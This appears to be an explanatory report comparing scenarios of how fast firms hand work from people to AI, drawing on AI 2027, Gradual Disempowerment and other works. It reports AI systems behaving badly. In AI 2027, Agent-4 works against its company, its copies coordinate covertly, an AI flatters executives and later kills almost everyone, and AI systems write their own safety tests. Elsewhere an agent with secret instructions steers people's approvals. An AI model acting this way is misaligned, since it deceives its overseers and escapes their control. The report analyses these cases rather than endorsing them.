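# How fast, and why, firms pass from human to AI operation: comparing the scenarios

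## What it means for a firm to pass to AI, and how speed is measured

A firm passes to AI as AI systems take over its work, checking and decisions from people. The handover begins when staff ask a chatbot for advice and, if it goes all the way, ends with a firm that employs nobody. Some firms have already gone part of the way. The German insurance group Allianz reports in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* that 49.7% of its pet insurance claims in Germany were processed fully automatically in 2025.

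Forecasters, economists and AI companies have written many scenarios of how the rest of the transition could go, and they disagree about the cause. Some expect firms to remove people because their rivals have done so. Others expect a firm to hand over each function once software can do it well enough. Still others stress the choices of owners, managers and governments, who may hand over early or refuse for decades. Estimates of the time needed range from months to decades, partly because authors are timing different events, such as the appearance of the first firm without employees or the point when most firms have none.

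### Execution, review and decision

A mid-sized insurer might employ a hundred people in its claims department. Most of them execute the work by reading claims, looking up policies, estimating losses and drafting replies. Senior handlers and auditors review files for errors and fraud. A few people make the decisions. They authorize payments and choose which claims to fast-track, what kinds of fraud to investigate and when to fight a customer in court.

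*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses this division to describe AI developers that delegate their own research to AI. It splits decision into direction-setting, which is choosing which questions to pursue, and authorization, which is approving go/no-go choices whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse. Under its definition, the handover is complete only when AI systems have both the capability and the authority to do all three kinds of work with no person involved. A system can have one without the other. An insurer may own software that could settle claims but forbid it to, or may let software settle claims even though it does so badly.

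AI agents make the handover of execution possible. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as databases and payment systems, without a person directing each step. For example, a chatbot can tell a claims handler what a policy covers, while an agent can open the claim, find the policy, compare the date of the loss with weather records and prepare the payment.

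The way careers progress helps explain why decisions are harder to hand over. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how its new staff carry out tasks that someone else specified, more experienced staff receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior choose which problems to work on. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals. Work in an insurer's claims department ranges similarly from filling in a loss estimate to deciding how hard to contest storm damage, so quick progress on the simpler tasks is weak evidence of progress on the decisions.

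### Five stages in a claims department

| Stage | Execution | Review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises | People | People | People |
| AI executes, people check | AI | People | People |
| AI checks AI | AI | AI; people read summaries or samples | People |
| AI decides, people hold nominal roles | AI | AI | AI in practice, people on paper |
| No people remain | AI | AI | AI |

When AI only advises, an insurance claims handler asks a model whether a policy covers a burst pipe and then processes the claim herself. Once AI executes and people check, agents assemble the file and propose a payout, and the handler reviews and corrects their work.

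Where AI checks AI, an auditing agent reads the other agents' files before any person does. Allianz does something close to this in Australia, where its Project Nemo handles small claims for food that spoils after storms. *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*, a summary of a case study by the research firm Emerj, lists agents for planning, coverage, weather, fraud, payout and audit, which finish in under five minutes. A claims professional then reads the audit summary and authorizes the payment. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes professionals as always reviewing the outcome, but a professional who works from an agent's summary has already left much of the review to AI.

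A nominal human role is a post that law or custom reserves for a person who in practice approves what AI proposes, such as the insurer's claims director who signs several hundred payments a day and changes none of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems for systems that stop to ask a person's permission. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which 86% of people's choices matched the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favor. How much of that is due to the agent's influence depends on how often people would have picked the option unaided. Pistillo and colleagues also propose that AI developers plant flawed proposals among the real ones and count how many the person overrides, a test that an insurer could copy. If the director approves every flawed proposal, the role is nominal.

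Different parts of a firm can be at different stages. Allianz settles almost half of its German pet claims automatically, while a person still signs each Nemo payout in Australia. Averages over a whole firm can therefore mislead. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may remain involved in most of a company's work on average while AI already leads every task in one line of work.

### The AL0 to AL5 scale

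Engineers have long used ladders of this kind. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, and counts the well-known levels of driving automation among their descendants. The ladder that AI companies now use for their own work comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, its authors, broke AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5:

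- **AL0:** AI adds nothing.
- **AL1:** AI is occasionally convenient, for lookups or polishing text, but does not change how the work gets done.
- **AL2:** AI assists. It speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- **AL3:** AI collaborates. It does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the calls and stitches the pieces together.
- **AL4:** AI leads. It completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output.
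- **AL5:** AI works end to end with little or no human involvement.

Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings quite subjective, but their scale has spread. Anthropic means AL4 when it says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, a claim Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. AL5, the top level, covers decisions as well as execution. According to Anthropic's account, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it.

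For the insurer, AL1 and AL2 correspond to AI that advises, and AL3 to the beginnings of AI that executes while people check. AL4 is much less precise. It could describe a handler who reads every file, a manager who reads an audit agent's summary, or a director who signs without reading, since all three "approve outputs". The scale measures how much people are involved but not whether their involvement ever changes a result.

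*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* instead ranks agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. This scale has the opposite weakness, because the role is a design choice and doesn't depend on how well the system works. The paper puts The AI Scientist, a program that does research, at the top level, whereas *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation.

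### What could move the insurer up a step

Any of three drivers could lead the insurer to replace the people who check the agents' files with an auditing agent.

**Competitive pressure** is the threat of losing customers, capital or rank to rivals that use fewer people or move faster. Suppose a rival pays claims within a day and the insurer takes three. Once agents do the work, most of those three days are human latency, the time a process spends waiting for a person to act, check or approve. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Their argument about the consequences rests on Amdahl's law, a result from computing. If a part that takes a share p of a process's total time becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

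Suppose execution, review and authorization each take the insurer 24 hours, and agents need one hour for each. Handing over execution cuts the total from 72 hours to 49, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Handing over review as well cuts it to 26 hours, a further speed-up of 1.9 times, and handing over authorization cuts it to 3 hours, a further speed-up of 8.7 times. Each handover speeds up the process by a larger factor than the one before, and Pistillo and colleagues conclude that firms lose more and more by holding back.

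That conclusion fits an AI developer better than an insurer. A developer that uses each model to build the next one gains every time its speed multiplies. The insurer saves the same 23 hours at each step, and a customer with a spoiled freezer cares about the hours saved. Insurers may face more pressure from price than from speed. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, companies that are slow to automate go out of business over the mid and late 2030s because they cannot compete on price.

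**A capability threshold** is the level of skill and reliability at which an agent can take over a function. If reaching that threshold drives the change, the insurer installs the auditing agent once it catches errors as well as the checkers do, whether or not its rivals have done so. A common measure of skill is the task horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built the measure by placing tasks on one scale according to how long they take a human expert, from a second to a full day. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% fails half the time on two-hour tasks, too often for an insurer's payment system.

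Reliability is therefore a separate matter, covering how consistently an agent succeeds across repeated and varied use and how bad its failures are. Errors add up when agents work in sequence. If seven agents work on a file in turn and each gets 99% of files right, independently of the others, about 93% of files will have no errors. An auditing agent may catch some of the faulty files, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee.

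How good an AI must be before a firm will use it also depends on the firm's alternative. A commenter on *Looking back from 2041* says that many small companies that cannot afford a project manager would accept an automated one, even if it is worse than a professional. The commenter also expects the many tasks within "management" to become automatable at different times, so one firm would cross several thresholds over a period of years.

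**Strategic choice** is a decision by owners, executives or governments to hand operation to AI, or to hold back, when neither rivals nor AI capability forces the decision. The insurer's board might want to cope with storm seasons without hiring temporary staff, or the chief executive might want to be first. A firm can also choose to keep humans in charge. Insurance News quoted Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz, as saying of the Australian project, "We scoped it intentionally", and Allianz describes the human sign-off as a principle rather than a gap in the software. This is the company's own publicity, and a firm that fears regulators or lawsuits has good reason to call its caution a principle.

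Any of the three drivers would leave the insurer with the same organization chart, and they can also act together. Under enough pressure, the insurer might install an auditing agent that misses more errors than the checkers did, because rivals pay claims sooner and it can't wait for the threshold. To identify the driver in a real case, one has to ask what would have happened without it. For example, would the insurer still have made the change if its rivals had kept their checkers, or if the software had been no better than last year's?

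### Three measures of speed

"How fast" can mean when the handover starts, how long it takes inside one firm, or how long it takes to spread across the economy. Scenarios often give only one of these and leave readers to assume the others.

The date the handover starts depends on which event counts as the start. In *Looking back from 2041*, it could be workers consulting AI every day, which happens by the mid to late 2020s, or the first corporations with no human workers, which appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks.

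Duration inside a firm is the time between two named stages, for instance from AI that executes under human checking to AI that decides. Better agents shorten it only in part. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people need time to fit AI into their workflows. A technology needs changes in workflow, skills, data and management before it pays off, which economists call organizational complementarities. The insurer might have to rewrite its policies in a form that agents can apply, clean up twenty years of claim records and retrain its auditors before an auditing agent saves it anything.

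Diffusion, the spread of AI operation across the economy, needs its own measure, such as the year in which AI-run insurers hold half the market. Diffusion can be faster than the handover inside any existing firm, because new firms can start without staff and take customers from old ones. By the end of *Looking back from 2041*, AI essentially runs a clear majority of new companies, while most countries still require a human board. *Four views of AI automation* similarly distinguishes automation at the level of the model, the researcher, the AI lab and the whole economy. A figure for one level does not apply to the others. Pistillo and colleagues write that leading AI companies expect to finish handing over their research to AI between 2027 and 2028, but those dates cover one function at a handful of firms, so an insurer can infer very little from them about its own industry.

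*Looking back from 2041* describes a change that starts early but moves slowly, visible in the 2020s and still incomplete fifteen years later. The essay presents this as one possible path, not a prediction. Another commenter on the essay suggests a quicker path, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that this way of running companies becomes popular and then almost immediately out of date. That change could begin late and still be over quickly.

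Two insurers illustrate the difference. One adopts AI advice in 2026, lets agents execute in 2030, lets them check each other in 2034 and reaches nominal human roles in 2038. The other does nothing until 2035, when agents can already do most of the work, and reaches nominal roles by the end of 2036. In 2034 the second insurer would appear to be behind, but two years later it would be ahead. Staff at the first would have twelve years to retrain or retire, while staff at the second would have less than two.

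## Scenarios in which the handover takes months or a few years

The fastest handovers that forecasters describe begin inside an AI company, because its agents can work on building better agents. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows one such company month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo founded the group to produce the sequel to his 2021 forecast. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

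*AI 2027* describes in detail how a fictional firm, OpenBrain, hands its research over to a series of AI agents, though much of the scenario concerns espionage, the rivalry between the United States and China, and whether AI systems adopt the goals their makers intend. OpenBrain is a technology company of roughly 3,000 people that leads its competitors by three to nine months.

### What each agent takes over at OpenBrain

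The scenario tracks OpenBrain's speed with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run but leaves out growth in computing power, which the AI Futures Project counts as the other half of AI progress.

| Date | Agent | Work it takes over | Multiplier | What people still do |
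|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Well-specified coding problems | 1.5 | Split work into small pieces and manage the agent closely |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Designing and running experiments, almost as well as top experts | 3 | Manage a team of agents each, and choose what to study |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | All coding | 4 | Manage agents, and choose what to study |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Most research, and some advice to management | 10 | Give high-level feedback, though most staff no longer contribute |
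| September 2027 | Agent-4 | All AI research, cybersecurity and much of the daily operation | 50 | Oversee the agents roughly as a board oversees a company |

The AI workforce grows much faster than the pace of research. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI. Experiments still need computer time, and each additional coder adds less than the one before. By June research goes ten times as fast, but computing power is still growing at its normal rate. If half of progress comes from research and half from growth in computing power, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast as usual, close to the speed-up of about 5 that the scenario gives.

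People gradually become less able to follow and direct the work. In April 2027 they need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so OpenBrain has Agent-2 help supervise it. By June some employees harm the work by micromanaging their agents, while others watch performance climb on their screens. The best researchers still contribute "research taste", the judgment about what to study and which experiments to run, but the agents often reply that they tested an idea three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. By September people can barely follow the agents' work.

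In the scenario, OpenBrain's research in June would slow by 50% without the remaining researchers, and the multiplier would fall from 10 to 5. OpenBrain therefore has good reason to keep this small group, whose work still doubles the company's speed when most of their colleagues add nothing.

### What moves OpenBrain from one step to the next

OpenBrain begins in 2025 by choosing to concentrate on agents that speed up AI research rather than on products for sale. It does this to beat its American competitors and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, so competitive pressure already influences its decisions.

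From then until the summer of 2027, the timing of each handover depends on what the AI can do. Agent-3 takes over coding when it codes better than anyone at the company. People supply the research taste for a few months longer, because feedback on it is slower and training data scarcer. Executives also come to rely on Agent-3's strategic advice as it builds a record of good short-term decisions. Its habit of telling people what they want to hear makes it less useful for decisions whose results are hard to judge.

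Some employees also lose their roles because of government security requirements rather than automation. In May 2027 OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety. Agents do so much of the work by then that losing these employees does the company little harm.

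In September the race with DeepCent becomes the main force behind the handover. The safety team gathers evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks management to stop using it. Management is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

### The vote that splits the story

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee. The committee must decide whether the company may keep using Agent-4, and AI Futures Project wrote an ending for each decision. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Agent-4 is equally capable and DeepCent equally close in both, so the endings differ only because two members vote differently.

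In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which wins the committee's trust. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Human roles at OpenBrain are then nominal, about two and a half years after its agents began to carry out work under close supervision. By 2029 managers elsewhere in the economy also have only nominal roles. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

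In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers then catch the copies contradicting each other, and the company shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain recovers because the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to close the trailing American projects and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

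Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, so the vote delays it by about four months. Even after the slowdown, human safety researchers cannot keep pace with the agents by April 2028, and AI systems have written most of their own safety tests. The committee's choice affects who ends up in control much more than how long the handover takes.

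The slowdown also depends on the state stepping in. If OpenBrain had slowed down alone, it would have lost its lead with no way to regain it. An insurer that paused its claims agents would similarly risk falling behind, unless a regulator paused its rivals' agents too. The AI Futures Project does not present the slowdown ending as a recommendation.

### When the agents reach other companies

Rivals largely determine when OpenBrain sells its agents. It releases Agent-1 in early 2026, after competing models matched its previous one, and follows with a version ten times cheaper late that year. It keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, partly because they are dangerous and partly because it wants to use them for research. In July 2027, the trailing American companies release models almost as good as the coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as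 much as Agent-3 and outperforms a typical OpenBrain employee.

In AI 2027, hiring of new programmers nearly stops, and several startups promise to replace people in almost every white-collar profession. By October 2027 AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, although unemployment has risen by only 1% over the year. The scenario describes this change in far less detail than it describes OpenBrain, its leading AI company. It mentions that consultants who fit AI into businesses do well, and that in late 2026 the Department of Defense is slow to adopt agents because of its bureaucracy and purchasing rules. It doesn't describe how an ordinary firm, such as an insurer, reorganizes its claims department between July and October.

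### How fast the authors thought it would go

The AI Futures Project called the story its best guess at publication, and many readers took it as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note saying that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later. A forecaster who thinks an event may come soon, but may also take decades, will have a most likely year well before the median, which is the year by which the event has an even chance of having happened. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for the "superhuman coder" that OpenBrain builds in March 2027. In a comment on the LessWrong post *My AI predictions for 2027*, a co-author placed the story at roughly the 80th percentile of aggressiveness, which implies about a one-in-five chance of faster progress.

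*AI 2027* is a fast scenario mainly because it starts early. Over 2027, its AI agents go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. That one-year climb is roughly the group's median guess, but they thought it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. Progress on speeding up AI research with AI was well behind the predicted pace, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the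 initial speed-up. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the climb to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

The leading American companies were zero to two months apart, whereas the scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. A closer race gives the leader less time for caution, so the slowdown ending would be harder to carry out than the story suggests.

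These grades are a weak test of the part of the scenario that matters most for firms. The group wrote that its forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends and was much better grounded than what followed. A scenario could be right about revenue and benchmark scores for two years and still be wrong about whether agents can run a company in the third year.

By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines that milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. This compares AI alone with people alone, and a company past that point might still do best with both together. OpenBrain keeps its engineers after March 2027 for this reason. Even an accurate date for the milestone would therefore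 not be the date the engineers leave.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimated pace to 70–90% of the scenario's. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They judged the section on China a miss, since they had seen no sign that the Chinese government had merged its AI projects as the story describes. They also set out a simple way to forecast the milestone. Let *u* be today's coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months and the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait in months is:

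*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20, which give a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. If today's uplift is 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study it believes was biased downward, the wait is 33 months, until mid-2029. If it is 4, the average answer in an April survey of Anthropic's staff, the wait is 13 months, until September 2027.

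Lifland and his co-authors also say that their forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The dates therefore leave out the kind of decision that determines the outcome of *AI 2027*. They are estimates of when agents could take over, and the real date would be later if a firm or a state held back.

The newest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is the most aggressive. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in November that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone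 deliberately slows progress. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team with no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

They published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, and their conclusion rests on one rough estimate for one company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility.

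### Patel's fully automated firm

*AI 2027* describes how a firm might lose its human workers. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel instead considers how a firm would work once AI filled every job, including management. Patel, a podcast host, developed the essay with the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He assumes AI that can do nearly anything a person can, and argues that its greatest advantages come from being digital.

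**Copying** ends the shortage of talent. A firm that has one outstanding engineer in software form can run a million copies, each with the same judgment and unwritten knowledge. It can also copy managers and whole teams that work well together. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that could review every piece of code and answer every customer.

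Merging lets a central model absorb what all the copies learn. A human chief executive works from filtered reports, while an AI chief executive could take in every customer conversation and engineering decision.

Once a role costs only the computing power it uses, a firm can spend the most on its most valuable decisions. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive.

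Patel also expects such firms to evolve faster than human ones. A successful company today cannot clone its culture, but a company made of software could copy itself into new markets. He expects easier internal coordination to let firms grow much larger, but doubts that one of them would take over the whole economy, because a very large firm needs profits and losses from an outside market to learn when its plans are wrong.

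An insurer could copy one working claims agent to staff a whole department almost immediately. But every copy would repeat the first agent's mistakes, such as misreading a clause about flood damage. A human department might catch such an error sooner, because people make different mistakes. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a related trade-off when it gives up the advantage of shared memory as its first precaution.

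The essay argues that a fully automated firm would outcompete human ones, so rivals would have to follow. It gives no timetable, and the argument would apply whether the first such firm appeared in 2028 or 2058. Patel presents the essay as casual speculation and says he is "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

### Why AI research comes first, and whether other work follows

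Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* summarizes the "AI 2027 worldview" as the idea that automating AI research leads to a surge in AI capabilities. An AI company has unusual reasons to automate its own research first. It understands the agents, it gains from every improvement to them, and much of the work is code that a computer can test. Automating this research speeds up the development of the next generation of agents. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its automated coders to build training exercises for the skills its agents lack, until it has a system that can learn almost any job. Other firms then receive a nearly finished system, without waiting years for developers to automate their trades one at a time.

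The scenario depends on AI progress spreading from coding to other work. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The scenario assumes that by 2027 models have become good at judging more subjective work, so the same training methods can be used there too. The evidence so far comes from the easier case, tasks with verifiable answers. Lifland and his co-authors cite preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which the model Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on such tasks.

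Other firms differ from an AI lab in ways that could stop the chain there. Their data are worse. OpenBrain logs its own experiments and pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, and it still finds research taste hard to teach because feedback is slow. An insurer that contests a storm claim may wait years for a court to show whether it was right, and the reasons for its decision may exist only in a handler's memory. Its staff are also less prepared to manage AI agents. OpenBrain's researchers built the agents they manage, while claims handlers would have to learn from consultants how to supervise them. Errors also do more harm, since a wrongly refused claim can leave a family without a home and the insurer with a lawsuit, while a failed experiment wastes computer time. Obstacles like these are central to the much slower path that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor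 describe in *AI as Normal Technology*.

*AI 2027* contains a partial answer. When Agent-5 reaches the public in 2028, it has only a few months of experience in most professions, but it makes up for this by learning faster than any person and drawing on everything in print. If agents could learn like that, missing data would delay an insurer by only weeks. But this answer requires superintelligence, and it cannot explain how AI does a quarter of 2024's remote jobs by October 2027, when the public has nothing better than Agent-3-mini. For that to happen, ordinary firms would have to adopt weaker agents within months, with the records and staff they already have.

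Patel's argument also implies that other firms have some protection. He expects that once anyone can copy skilled labor, a firm's advantage will lie in its industry-specific knowledge and data. General Motors could clone Tesla's engineers but would still lack the millions of hours of driving on which Tesla trained its software. Similarly, a new AI-run insurer could start with a thousand expert adjusters but would have no record of which past storm claims were false. An established insurer may have twenty years of such records, and its board can decide whether to let another company's agents learn from them.

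## Scenarios in which the handover takes a decade or more

The slower scenarios begin in ordinary offices rather than in AI companies. Staff get used to AI tools, managers rebuild the work around them, and firms that lag behind lose customers over several years. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *A brief history of the automated corporation: Looking back from 2041*, published in November 2024, is the most detailed of these scenarios.

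### From asking AI for advice to nominal officers

In this scenario, AI becomes reasonably reliable at many tasks in the mid-to-late 2020s, and workers consult it every day. Companies start to collect data showing exactly what they want from each task. Managers then reshape the work into forms that software handles well, often with off-the-shelf products, and automate more and more of it this way. The AI systems are mostly specialized tools that run briefly for one task, and are little like the digital employees of *AI 2027*. An insurer, for example, would turn every claim into a standard file and use one system to estimate hail damage and another to check the policy, but would never have an AI that does the whole job of a claims handler.

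In the early-to-mid 2030s, firms begin to take advice from specialized AI, or from consultants who rely on it, on which parts of a workflow to automate and how. At first, experts and managers watch the automated parts closely and correct errors. Before long, software can do most of this checking, or firms no longer need it. People then decide only how to arrange the workflows and connect them to the work that humans still do.

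The first companies without human workers appear in 2032. They are mostly gimmicks, and their human boards do something close to management, but they show that the concept works. Over the next few years, many firms automate their whole management layer, leaving a human board, human employees doing the tasks that suit people best, and almost nobody in between. Many firms keep people for physical work until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s.

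Over the mid and late 2030s, many slow adopters close because they can't compete on price. The strength of this pressure depends on labor's share of a firm's price. Suppose staff cost an insurer 15% of its premiums. A rival that cuts its staff costs by four-fifths can charge 12% less and earn the same profit on each policy. An insurer with a 5% margin can't match that price for long without cutting staff as well. If staff cost only 3% of premiums, the same cut would lower the price by 2.4%, and a slow insurer might survive for years.

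By 2041, when AI essentially runs most new companies, every country except two small ones still requires human directors, and several jurisdictions still require human officers. People in these posts increasingly leave much or all of their work to AI. Companies that no human controls, even in theory, remain a tiny fraction of the total.

Governments intervene several times without reversing the trend. Regulators break up the conglomerates that form when the firms with the most data on successful management start new companies. After scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make providers of automated services liable if their systems help a client break the law. The main providers then refuse such work, and small providers in a gray market take it on and go bankrupt when their clients are caught. Most regulators adopt new technology much more slowly than the companies they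 oversee, partly because of lobbying.

In Cotton-Barratt's scenario, research is among the last activities to pass to fully automated groups, while in the AI Futures Project's it is the first. Technological progress in Cotton-Barratt's scenario is only 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2030–2035 as in 2020–2025, so ordinary firms have time to learn how to use each generation of AI before a much better one arrives. The scenario's fifteen-year span depends on research being automated late. Anthropic's rating that Claude already leads 26% of the company's AI research counts against that assumption, though Anthropic was judging its own work with its own models.

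### Four pressures on firms

Cotton-Barratt's imagined history barely explains why so few companies or governments hold out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an argument for why. The two works are not independent, since Cotton-Barratt thanks Raymond Douglas for comments on his.

"Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper about society as a whole, argues that companies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human labor and thought. If AI supplies the labor and thought, companies and states have less reason to serve people, and people's votes and purchases also have less influence. This can happen without any AI system disobeying. Four pressures push firms to hand this work to AI.

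The most familiar pressure is competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use. A company that insists on strict human oversight would then fall behind one that gives up control, so firms would be pushed to hand over review and decisions as well as routine tasks.

Investors also push firms toward AI, because a firm can copy AI workers but not people. After a hurricane, an insurer with AI claims agents could run ten times as many the same afternoon, while one that relies on people would have to borrow adjusters from other regions. Investors will prefer firms that can expand this way, even if customers see no difference in an ordinary week.

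Gaps in regulation make AI cheaper relative to employees. Employers owe their staff minimum wages, safe workplaces and social security contributions, but few comparable rules apply to software. Suppose a claims handler earns €50,000 and payroll charges add €10,000. An agent that does the same work for €55,000 saves the insurer €5,000, even though it costs more than the handler's wage. A tax or a rule can therefore bring the handover forward by years, even if agents become no more capable.

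In anticipatory disinvestment, firms and workers who expect AI to take over a skill stop paying to develop it before agents are good enough to do the work. If an insurer needs five years to train a senior adjuster and expects agents to do the job in four, it has little reason to take on trainees. If the agents arrive six years late, the insurer's forecast will have left it short of adjusters, and it will have to rely on mediocre agents or pay heavily for the few experts left. This can happen without pressure from rivals and without the firm ever deciding to hand work over. It is reversible for a while, because higher pay would draw people back into training, but the shortage would last until they were trained.

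### How gradual is gradual?

Kulveit and colleagues give no timescale of their own. The only dates in the paper, 2030 to 2040, come from a 2024 piece they quote by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. They set out why firms would remove people, and their argument would hold whether the process took five years or fifty.

Several readers who accept the argument for gradual disempowerment expect it to happen quickly. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes "gradual" to mean slower than a sudden AI takeover. He says that "in terms of years we're not talking that many of them", and reports that Benjamin Todd, who summarized the paper, suggested 5 to 10 years. The researcher known as Davidad put an irrecoverable loss of human control 1 to 5 years away. He put human extinction later, at 10 to 20 years, because robots are harder to build than software.

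These figures are for when humanity loses control of its future, and an insurer could replace its last claims handler long before or after that. They also depend on when one starts counting. In the paper, firms replace people as AI becomes more competitive than humans at almost every function. Someone who thinks AI is close to that level will expect a short process, while someone who counts from the first office chatbots, as Cotton-Barratt does, will get a much longer one from the same causes.

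Kulveit and colleagues suggest some brakes, including mandatory human oversight of key decisions, taxes on AI revenue and social norms against overly autonomous systems. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their money to influence the governments that might restrain them. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that mandatory oversight would work, because countries that enforce it would lose business to those that don't. An overseer who slows the system down by arguing with it is also likely to be replaced by someone who approves its decisions, so the required human role becomes nominal.

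Zvi Mowshowitz reports an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen that people will own the AI systems and so control them. Mowshowitz answers that many owners will deliberately let their systems act alone because this works better. Ordinary companies partly support both views, since shareholders never see a firm's daily decisions but can still sell the business or replace its managers. Whether the owners of an AI-run insurer would keep that power depends on whether they can tell good results from bad ones when AI also writes the reports.

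### Related accounts that rest on competition

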